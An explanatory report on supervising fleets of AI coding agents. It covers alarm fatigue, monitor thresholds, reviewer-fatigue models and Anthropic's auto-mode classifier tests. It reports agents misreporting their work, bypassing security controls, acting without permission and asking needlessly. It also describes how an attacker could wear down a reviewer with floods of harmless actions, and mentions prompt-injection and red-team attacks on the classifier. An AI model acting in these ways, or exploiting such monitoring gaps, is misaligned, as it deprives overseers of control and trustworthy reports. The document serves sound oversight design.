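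An hourly average also hides bursts. VanCamp describes a plant that averaged 16.5 alarms an hour, just below its action limit of 18, but the timeline showed long periods of unacceptable overload. A supervisor can be overloaded in the same way even when the hourly total fits the budget. If a shared password expires and all twenty agents ask for help at once, the last one will wait 38 minutes at 2 minutes per request.

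### How many people have managed

Experiments with drones and missiles have produced quite different estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) reviewed such studies in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*. People could manage up to twelve cruise missiles when the missiles flew themselves and people only had to make decisions about the mission. One study estimated that a person could control five combat drones, after allowing for the pace and demands of the mission. A person who had to handle both navigation and equipment such as cameras needed reliable automation to control even two small drones.

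The number therefore depends more on what the vehicles leave to the person than on any fixed human limit. It also depends on how they ask for permission. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues warn that requiring consent for every action can overload an operator with several drones, because each new drone adds decisions that only the operator can make. The twenty coding agents pose the same risk when they ask before installing packages and running tests. If they stopped asking, the engineer could supervise more of them, but mistakes that a review of those actions would have caught could get through.

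*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, gives more direct evidence about coding agents. The researchers interviewed 14 people at their own organisation who regularly ran several agent sessions at once. Eight of them typically ran three. The most each person had run themselves ranged from three to eight, though one described handing small, separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. The invitation asked for people with experience of more than two sessions at a time, so these were unusually heavy users, but their usual number was still well below the eleven in the textbook example.

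Developers often started a second session to fill the time they spent waiting for the first, but this spare time did not last. One developer who ran five or six sessions was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect", which sounds a lot like 100% utilisation.

Long and colleagues then built a tool with a screen for planning which tasks depend on others, a log of each session and a dashboard showing which agents were waiting. Sixteen developers worked on similar short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at their peak. They also reported that keeping track of the agents took less effort. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. With only sixteen people, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement in either.

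This result shows that the meaning of fan-out depends on how performance is defined, because neglect time ends when performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Measured by finished tasks, the tool increased the number of agents a developer could run. But the higher output and the developers' sense of control don't show whether developers could also catch mistakes from more agents. A company that sets its fleet size by output may therefore give each supervisor more agents than that person can check.

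A supervisor cannot read everything that even one busy agent writes. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens, or pieces of words, per second, while an average adult reads about 5. The agent writes six to nine times as fast as the supervisor reads. They also cite an Anthropic figure of roughly 3,200 words for a single user task. Reading that would take about 13 minutes, so only three such tasks would fit into the 42-minute budget. With a larger fleet, the supervisor has to decide what to leave unread.

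### Mental fatigue and boredom

A load budget counts the last request of the day the same as the first, but people who supervise a lot of AI report that the work tires them. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, a Harvard Business Review article by Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. "Brain fry" is their term for mental fatigue from excessive use or constant monitoring of AI tools.

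*'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026), a Fortune report on the survey, states that workers whose AI tasks required high oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Some respondents described a "fog" or "buzzing" that made them step away from their computers, and others said they made more small mistakes.

Workers who used up to three AI tools reported higher productivity, while those who used four or more reported much lower productivity. One tool can run twenty agents, and three tools might be a chatbot, a translator and a note-taking program, so this result does not establish a limit of three agents per person.

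The survey does not show that oversight caused the fatigue, because people with demanding jobs may have more AI output to check and also be more tired for other reasons. The answers were self-reported, and feeling overloaded is different from missing errors. Still, the responses fit the idea that reading and judging AI output is work, which a company should count when it decides how many agents to give someone. Respondents also reported less brain fry where managers provided training and support, although better-run companies may differ in other ways.

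Too little work can also leave supervisors distracted. In Hart's (2010) MIT master's thesis, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, people supervised a network of unmanned vehicles in a long, deliberately dull simulated mission where an automated planner did much of the work. Participants spent most of their time distracted, and their focused attention declined with each hour. They also kept themselves far busier than the task required, so high utilisation does not prove that the work was necessary.

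Hart's participants performed both better and worse than those in an earlier study with a moderate workload. Those who paid more focused attention tended to perform better, and the best performers either concentrated intensely or switched their attention in ways that kept them engaged. Some people therefore seem able to manage the risk of boredom, at least in a simulation.

Too little work becomes more of a concern as agents become more independent. Twenty agents that each needed 3 minutes of attention a day would take up one hour of an eight-hour shift, or about 12%. That is well below 30%, the level below which performance is again more likely to suffer, according to research cited by Nneji and Cummings. The fan-out formula would imply adding agents until the supervisor was busy. With neglect times of eight hours and interactions of 3 minutes, it gives 161 agents, but one person probably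 couldn't remember what each of them was supposed to be doing. The formula would need a much longer interaction time to account for this.

### Measuring the supervisor's load as it changes

A budget drawn up in advance cannot account for a supervisor who slept badly or has just spent half an hour on a difficult database problem. One option is to measure the supervisor's mental load directly. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites laboratory methods that estimate mental load with better than 90% accuracy, but these require eye trackers and body-worn sensors. Few office workers would welcome this equipment, and Conklin and colleagues consider it impractical on a submarine, the setting they have in mind.

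One proposal is to estimate a sailor's workload from data that the submarine already records. A sailor who monitors cybersecurity alerts also has other duties, which become more demanding when the submarine is near the surface or surrounded by other vessels. Under the draft rules, more than fifteen nearby vessels or at least three manoeuvres in the past hour would count as a high load. The system would then send the sailor fewer low-value alerts and shorter explanations. When the load was low, it would send more, partly to keep the sailor in practice.

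Conklin and colleagues treat the sailor's load and the danger of an attack separately. Opening a communications link can make an attack more likely without making the sailor busier, so the system should pass on more alerts when that happens. A similar separation would make sense for coding agents. A supervisor's load might depend on the number of unanswered prompts and recent switches between agents, while the danger would depend on whether an agent could reach the customer database. If both were high, pausing some agents would be safer than hiding their requests.

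The proposal is untested. Conklin and colleagues present the link between the submarine's data and the quality of human review as a hypothesis, and say that their thresholds need calibration against records of how people perform. They also recognise that the sailor could come to trust the system too much if it handles more alerts by itself, so they would keep every alert it handled for later audit and regularly make the sailor review some.

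The choice of data also creates a security problem. Conklin and colleagues exclude some signals from their load estimate, including how quickly the display changes, because an attacker might be able to influence them. If a supervisor's measured load rose with every message, a faulty or compromised agent could send hundreds of harmless messages, and the system would show the supervisor less.

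## Deciding which events should interrupt the supervisor

A load budget shows how many flags a supervisor can handle in an hour, but not which ones are worth the supervisor's time. HSE's rule that an alarm needs a defined response, and time to carry it out, can help with that choice. For AI agents, this means asking what the supervisor should do about each kind of flag, by when, and what happens if the supervisor does nothing.

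An unanswered approval prompt blocks the action, so for those prompts the last question should instead be what would happen if the agent went ahead without permission. The engineer with twenty agents might answer as follows.

| Event | What should the engineer do? | By when? | What happens otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent wants to delete a database table | Check which programs still query it, then accept or refuse | Before the deletion | Customer data may be gone for good |
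| An agent has repeated the same failing step for half an hour | Stop or redirect it | Within minutes | It keeps spending money and gets nothing done |
| An agent has changed a password setting on a test system | Check the change and reverse it if necessary | Today | The test system may be easier to break into |
| An agent wants to run some tests | Nothing | No deadline | The tests run |
| An agent has finished a third of its task | Nothing | No deadline | The work continues |

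An interruption is justified when the supervisor can do something useful in time and the harm from doing nothing would outweigh the lost attention. The deletion and the stuck agent meet both conditions. The password setting can go on a list that the engineer reads before going home, and a log is enough for the tests and the progress report.

A flag doesn't help when the supervisor has too little time to act on it. An agent can email a confidential file to the wrong person in a second, and a flag sent afterwards is too late to prevent the leak. Agents should therefore need approval to send files outside the company, or be blocked from sending them.

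### Correct alarms that need no response

In hospitals, many alarms can fail this test. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units for 31 days. Although the hospital had already limited sound to the alarms it considered clinically important, 381,560 alarms sounded, or 187 per bed per day.

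Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 of the heart rhythm alarms against the recorded signals and found that 88.8% were false. A patient brushing their teeth could produce a signal that looked like a dangerous rhythm. The share of false alarms ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation to 97% for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow rhythm, so the overall rate is a poor guide to either. An organisation that runs agents should likewise measure the share of false alarms separately for each kind of flag.

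Many of the true alarms needed no response either. The monitors sounded 4,361 alarms for a rhythm that, according to treatment guidelines, does not call for corrective drugs. Most were false, but even a perfect detector would have sounded the other 224 unnecessarily. Another 168 alarms were for real episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially deadly rhythm, but only 12 of the episodes lasted the 30 seconds at which the guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening. Waiting 30 seconds before sounding the alarm would have removed the other 156 alarms, but it would also have delayed help in the 12 emergencies.

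A few poorly fitted settings can cause many of the unnecessary alerts. One patient accounted for 45% of the alarms that the nurse scientists checked. Another patient's heart beat 130 to 135 times a minute, just above the hospital's standard limit of 130, and nobody adjusted the limit. For six days, that patient's monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour, including silent text messages. An AI agent whose normal work touches a restricted folder could set off a similar stream of alerts, and changing one setting might stop them.

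Security teams call an alarm a "benign trigger" when the tool detects what it was meant to detect but the activity is legitimate. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 people at seven security operations centres, which watch computer networks for attacks. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate, and most of the supposed false positives turned out to be benign triggers. One company sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use.

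A benign trigger counts as a false alarm here because the action was acceptable. Making the detector more accurate would not prevent it, since the detector already works as designed. Instead, someone has to add knowledge of the company's business. For coding agents, this might be a rule that deleting temporary files is normal, even though deleting files generally deserves a flag.

Some alarms mainly protect whoever sends them. Analysts working for outside customers told Alahmadi and colleagues that they passed on many alarms partly because they feared fines or looking incompetent. A company that sells agents has a similar reason to make its agents ask for approval too often, since it can then say that the customer approved whatever went wrong.

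### Failures that agents do not flag

Asking what each flag is for reveals unnecessary flags but not missing ones. Knowing what goes wrong in practice helps find the missing ones. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. They found 6,623 cases and sorted them into 23 categories, including these eight.

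| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Ran on without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Misreported what it had done | 10.3% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential action without asking | 4.2% |
| Bypassed a security control | 1.3% |
| Asked when it should have carried on | 1.2% |

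Reddit users complained about agents that failed to ask more than three times as often as about agents that asked unnecessarily. These counts are weak evidence that agents should ask more, because people probably post about a deleted database more readily than about a pointless question. In a follow-up study of 73 experienced users, the share who had experienced each failure was unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit.

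Participants in that study rated unnecessary questions among the least serious failures, at 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.2 for bypassing a security control. The low rating seems reasonable for a single question. But each participant judged a short written scenario, and a scenario about one needless question can't convey what it is like to answer sixty in an hour.

They also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. These included bypassing security controls, taking consequential actions without permission and misreporting completed work. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and they were judging scenarios rather than catching real failures, so the ranking is rough. Still, if an agent turns off a security check without asking, the supervisor gets no approval prompt about it.

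A separate monitor therefore has to raise some of the flags. It could watch for disabled security checks or changes to files outside the task, using records that the agent cannot edit. It could also detect when an agent is stuck. Of the 17 people who rated this failure, 11 had experienced it. One Reddit user described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. A monitor that counted repeated steps could have alerted the user much earlier.

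### Thresholds and base rates

A monitor of this kind often gives each action a risk score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it flags the action. A low threshold catches more dangerous actions but produces more false alarms. A miss is a harmful action that passes because the monitor didn't flag it or because the reviewer approved it.

Suppose a fleet takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the organisation can choose between a sensitive monitor and a strict one. All the numbers in this example are invented, including how well the reviewer does with each queue.

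| | Sensitive monitor | Strict monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions flagged | 9 | 7 |
| False alarms | 200 | 20 |
| Total flags | 209 | 27 |
| Precision | 4% | 26% |
| Assumed share of flagged dangers that the reviewer stops | 30% | 90% |
| Dangerous actions stopped, on average | 2.7 | 6.3 |

Precision is the share of flags that point to a real problem. At 4%, the sensitive monitor looks terrible, yet it wrongly flags only 2% of the acceptable actions. Its precision is low because dangerous actions are so rare. The general formula is:

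Precision = b × h ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, the share of actions that are dangerous; h is the share of dangerous actions the monitor flags; and f is the share of acceptable actions it flags. For the sensitive monitor, b is 0.1%, h is 90% and f is 2%. The same monitor would have a precision of 31% if 100 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, but less than 0.5% if only one were. The same monitor's flags therefore become less trustworthy as agents become safer.

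The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson described this problem in 2000 for systems that detect network intrusions. It is still a main cause of alert fatigue in security work, according to a survey of the research, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026).

In the example, the strict monitor prevents more dangers even though it flags fewer, because the reviewer is assumed to stop 90% of flagged dangers in the short queue but only 30% in the long one. The strict monitor flags 7 dangers, of which the reviewer stops an average of 6.3. The sensitive monitor flags 9, so it would prevent more only if the reviewer stopped over 70% of them.

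For the sensitive monitor to do at least as well, the reviewer must be at least seven ninths, or 78%, as effective with 209 flags as with 27. If queue length had no effect on the reviewer, the sensitive monitor would always do better. At two minutes each, 209 flags would take about seven hours, more than the load budget allows in an eight-hour day, while 27 would take under an hour.

The calculation treats all dangerous actions as equally harmful. Suppose the nine that the sensitive monitor flags include the seven that the strict one flags. With the sensitive monitor, the reviewer stops an average of 0.6 of the two extra actions, but 4.2 fewer of the other seven. The two extra actions would each have to be seven times as harmful as the others for the sensitive monitor to prevent as much harm as the strict one.

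People who set thresholds rarely do this second half of the calculation. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a "fail-safe approach" in safety-critical work, in which designers set thresholds very low so that the system misses as little as possible. This makes sense if only the monitor's misses count, but a low threshold may be more dangerous once the reviewer's misses are included.

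### The cry-wolf effect

The strict monitor's advantage depends on how much false alarms weaken the response to true ones, an effect psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. The rest tended to respond to all the alarms or none.

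If a supervisor did the same with the sensitive monitor and picked flags at random, they would respond to 4% of them and stop, on average, about 0.4 of the nine flagged dangers. With the strict monitor, they would stop 1.8 of seven. These estimates extrapolate well beyond the alarms the students saw, and supervisors can use a flag's content, rather than chance, to choose which ones to respond to.

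People leave far fewer alarms unanswered when they can check whether the alarms are true. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 people, in which between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true. When participants had no way to check and half or fewer of the alarms were true, most left a significant number unanswered. This happened far less when they could compare an alarm with the underlying data, even if checking took more effort. However, adding another task to their workload affected the result. The database's record of recent queries could therefore help the engineer take flags seriously, but probably less when the engineer is already overloaded.

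Manzey and colleagues also describe a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues, in which people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true but slowly when only 25% were. The strict monitor's precision is 26%, so the supervisor might respond slowly even to its flags. Occasional false alarms may also slow responses. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received a false warning of an approaching emergency vehicle later moved out of the way more slowly, though two false warnings had no more effect than one.

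Other studies found no significant drop in the dangers people caught. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, asked 51 people, recruited mainly through a university, to judge about fifty security alarms each. The alarms reported logins from two places too far apart for one person to have travelled between them in the time between logins. One group saw alarms that were 50% false, and the other saw alarms that were 86% false.

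People in the group with more false alarms took 21 seconds per alarm, compared with 16 in the other group. When they decided that an alarm was real, they were typically right only a third of the time, compared with 80% in the other group. They caught an average of 69% of the true attacks, compared with 78%, but this difference was not statistically significant and could be due to chance, since each of them saw only seven true attacks.

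If that drop were real and applied to the invented example, the reviewer would remain 88% as effective with the long queue, and the sensitive monitor would be the better choice. The assumed fall from 90% to 30% is much steeper. But both groups reviewed the same number of alarms in under an hour, so the experiment could not show the effect of a queue almost eight times as long. Layman and Roden also cite Sawyer and Hancock's phishing study, which found that people missed more threats when 99% of the emails were harmless. About 96% of the sensitive monitor's flags are false, which is between the levels in the two studies.

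Evidence from real workplaces is also mixed. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 warnings that two aircraft might come too close. Although 47% were false, controllers at centres with more false alerts did not ignore true ones more often or respond to them later. Many had already acted before the alert because they were watching the traffic themselves. An engineer who looks at an agent only when it sends a flag lacks that protection.

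Even in intensive care, where ignoring an alarm can be fatal, staff can respond poorly to alarms. Drew and colleagues recount a case made public in 2010 in which a patient died after several alarms for a low heart rate that nobody on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. The 31-day study counted alarms rather than nurses' responses, so it can't show how often alarms go unanswered. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* did measure responses, and found that intensive care nurses responded effectively to 39% of alarms before training and 47% afterwards. The remaining responses included silencing an alarm without investigating its cause. The reported figures don't show how many of these responses were due to false alarms.

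The American retailer Target had a similar failure in 2013, when hackers stole its customers' credit card data. A newly installed security tool detected the hackers' software, and Target's team in Bangalore alerted colleagues in Minneapolis, who did nothing. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the security team may have been sceptical of the alarm.

### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies the same reasoning to AI agents. The model looks for the best escalation rate, which is the share of agent actions sent to a person for a decision. It assumes that the reviewer becomes less reliable as the reviews add up:

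r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the chance that the reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly, ℓ is the number of reviews so far, and C is how many the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. After that, r falls by two percentage points with each review, reaching 80% at the 35th and 20% at the 65th, and then stays at 20%.

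Turan tested the model on 125 coding actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Some actions were disguised attacks, while others looked alarming but were harmless, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages. Simple rules scored the clear cases, and a language model gave the others a risk score from 0 to 100. The simulation then varied the threshold and counted how many of the 83 dangerous actions got through, either unflagged or missed by the tired reviewer.

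| Reviews before the reviewer tires (C) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When Turan included reviewer fatigue, sending everything to the reviewer was always worse than sending 64% to 72%. When Turan left fatigue out and counted an unflagged action that should have been blocked as fifty times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy was to escalate almost everything. The choice of policy therefore depends heavily on assumptions about the reviewer.

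Turan assumed a formula for reviewer fatigue and included no human reviewers. Turan says the result follows from that formula and calls for a study that measures how people tire. The formula also leaves out recovery, though people in Lee and colleagues' air traffic game seemed to recover during short breaks.

The escalation rates do not carry over to ordinary work either. Two thirds of the test actions were dangerous, compared with one in a thousand in the invented example. An escalation rate of 64% in that example would mean 6,400 flags. Even with similar tasks, the right rate depends on the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Presumably the second system was better at identifying which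 of its answers might be wrong.

Under the formula, if C is 25 and the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the queue, the reviewer stops about 37% of those among the sensitive monitor's 209 flags, or 3.3 of nine. With the strict monitor's 27 flags, the reviewer stops nearly all seven dangerous actions. In a single session, the sensitive monitor is the better choice only if the reviewer can handle more than about 130 flags before tiring. If breaks restore the reviewer completely, spreading the 209 flags over several short sessions could also make the sensitive monitor the better choice. An organisation therefore needs to know how quickly its reviewers tire and recover before it can choose a threshold this way.

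Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions three times, as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa (κ), was 0.52, which is usually described as moderate. A kappa of 0 means reviewers agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they agree completely. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Instructions about risk can therefore change a model's judgement a great deal, but this result doesn't show how much human supervisors would disagree. An organisation should probably still write down how much risk it accepts, since otherwise each supervisor will apply a different standard.

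Attackers can also exploit a reviewer's fatigue. In another simulation, Turan hid one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. When the monitor flagged 88% of routine actions, the malicious action had a 40% chance of getting past the reviewer after 50 harmless ones. When it flagged 26%, the chance stayed at zero until there were about 100. Both results depend on the same fatigue formula, and in either case an attacker who sends enough harmless actions eventually wears the reviewer down.

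### Harm that nobody flags

Critics of stricter thresholds can point out that the strict monitor misses three of the ten dangerous actions, while the sensitive one misses only one. A reviewer is unlikely to catch a dangerous action in a long queue, but cannot catch one that was never flagged. The organisation may not discover its mistake, because it would also see fewer flags and no reported problems if the agents were acting safely.

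Exceptions can also outlive the reasons for them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of the rules that security tools use to detect attacks, reports that exceptions added to suppress false positives accumulate and persist. An exception for deletions in a temporary folder may be sensible when it is added, but it becomes dangerous if someone later stores customer files there and nobody remembers the exception. Giving each exception an owner and an expiry date would at least force someone to review it.

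A monitor can record an action without interrupting anyone, which is the best reply to the objection. The organisation could use the strict threshold for interruptions and the sensitive one for a log. In the example, the log would contain 182 further actions, two of them dangerous, for someone to review later. Neither threshold flags the tenth dangerous action, so the organisation would also have to sample unflagged actions.

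*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) likewise includes retrospective audits among its safeguards. It also proposes tracking whether people disagree with an agent less often as they tire or as the work becomes more complex. A falling rate of disagreement could mean the agent has improved, but if the rate falls every afternoon and recovers every morning, fatigue is the more likely explanation.

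A log cannot restore a deleted table, though, so actions that nobody can undo should keep their approval prompts even if most of those prompts are false alarms. The engineer can make time for these prompts by letting agents run tests without approval.

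## Choosing which approvals to give to an automated check

A rule that lets agents run tests without approval is easy to write because running tests is nearly always harmless. Deleting a folder is harder to cover with a rule, since it might clear out temporary files or destroy a month's work, depending on the folder and what the user asked for. An organisation can leave such decisions to a classifier, a second AI model that reads each proposed action and allows or blocks it. The classifier will make mistakes, so the organisation needs to know whether it makes more than the person it replaces.

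### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Claude Code used to ask its users before running most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, in which a classifier checks commands instead, the default for individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence behind the change, including an experiment that compared the classifier with people.

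A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The engineer with sixty requests an hour would reach 50 prompts within the first hour.

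Fatigue can explain only part of the testers' poor result, since they caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even when they were fresh. Turan's model of a tiring reviewer starts with perfect detection and never falls below 20%, so these testers started below the model's lowest level. If other reviewers are like them, regular breaks would at best bring detection back to about 17%.

### What a person adds to the classifier

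Only 6 of the 143 commands that testers refused were ones the classifier had allowed. The rest of the results follow from that number.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone stopped 89.0% of the 1,053 commands. If either the classifier or a person could stop a command, 943 would have been stopped, or 89.6%. Also asking a person about every action would therefore have raised the share by only a little more than half a percentage point.

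The testers refused 15% of the commands the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of 6. The commands that got past the classifier probably looked harmless to people too. If so, a second reader of the same command is less useful than different evidence, such as the database's record of which programs still use a table.

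The 89.6% also depends on letting either the classifier or the person refuse a command. If the classifier only flagged commands and left the decision to the person, the two would have stopped 137 commands, or 13%, assuming people treated flagged prompts like any others. People would presumably take more care over a rare prompt marked as risky, but a smaller experiment suggests the extra care may not be enough.

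Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. One group decided on all 18 and blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. For another group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participants. This group had only ten actions to decide on, but blocked just 53.9% of the overreaching ones. If the model had blocked those ten actions itself, it would have stopped all seven overreaching ones, along with three that the task required.

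Yan's participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, so 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention. Yan's participants read descriptions in everyday language and made at most 18 decisions, more than a third of which involved an excessive action. Not all their approvals were mistakes. For example, most let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers might welcome.

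### Limits of the comparison

Anthropic tested auto mode itself and has good reason to want it to look safe, because it benefits from adoption and reports that business customers who use the feature submit about 25% more code changes. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still misses 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

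The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had no data to lose and didn't know the code as an owner would. Someone who has spent a year building a database might notice a command that deletes it, even after fifty harmless prompts. The results therefore apply more to people clicking through unfamiliar prompts than to an engineer responsible for a live system. Some of the fall from 17% to 5% could also reflect differences between testers, if the fastest readers were the ones who got through fifty prompts.

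The prompt itself can also limit user review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. A short command can start a long script, so a person may read the whole prompt and still not know what they are approving. Better prompts might have helped Anthropic's testers, but the experiment did not test any.

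A test made up only of dangerous commands also can't reveal false alarms, because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports a test on 10,000 actions from the company's employees' sessions. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the acceptable ones. Its first stage, a quick filter set to block when in doubt, wrongly blocks 8.5% of acceptable actions. To lower that rate, a slower second stage reasons through whatever the filter stopped.

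At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the hypothetical fleet's 10,000 actions would produce about 40 false alarms. A person who spent two minutes on each would need 80 minutes to review them. In auto mode, the refusal usually goes back to the agent, which looks for another way to do the job, so most false alarms take none of the supervisor's time.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also tried the classifier on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. It missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user may have asked an agent to tidy up some work without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history.

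The user is well placed to correct this mistake because they know best what the request meant. Anthropic's testers had little chance to show that advantage because the projects were not theirs. People working on their own code might catch more than 5% of the classifier's misses, so the combined figure of 89.6% may understate how much they add.

Evidence from ordinary work is weaker but consistent with the experiment. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had a model grade each for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as an action such as deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

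Nobody assigned these users to a mode at random, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they gave their agents. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose that 10 sessions in each mode had caused serious harm, but the safety systems had flagged 159 sessions in manual mode and 417 in auto mode. The shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the number of harmful sessions was the same. The real numbers may be nothing like this, but readers can't rule it out from the percentages alone.

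Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also built artificial attacks to find the classifier's failures, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen it. The share of attacks it missed then fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but let through about 2% of those the old version had caught. Apollo made the attacks deliberately difficult, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work.

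Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether instructions hidden in material an agent reads could turn it against its user. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without approval checks, so the result is weak evidence that the classifier works. The benefit was clearer for OpenAI's Codex, a rival coding agent whose automated reviewer cut successful attacks from 19% to just under 6%, though OpenAI has since released a new version.

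### Approving plans instead of commands

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts for actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped reading, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of actions if one in a thousand were dangerous. It doesn't show that people trust the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. The 97% is worrying because people in the experiment approved most of the clearly dangerous commands.

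The contrast with plans suggests asking people fewer, larger questions. A plan describes the work in ordinary language before the agent starts, so the user can compare it with what they wanted. Developers also seem to pay attention to whether the agent is doing what they wanted. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, at 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Only 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

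Developers who review an agent's code carefully are only slightly more careful when approving its actions. Among those who thoroughly reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who had not (70% against 43%). These are survey answers from volunteers, but they weaken the argument that approval prompts would work if people understood the risks.

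The engineer would also have time to review whole plans. Five of the twenty agents finish a job each hour, so there are five new plans to read. At five minutes each, they take 25 of the 42 minutes in the load budget, leaving 17 for actions that still need individual approval. Answering the sixty requests separately would have taken 120 minutes.

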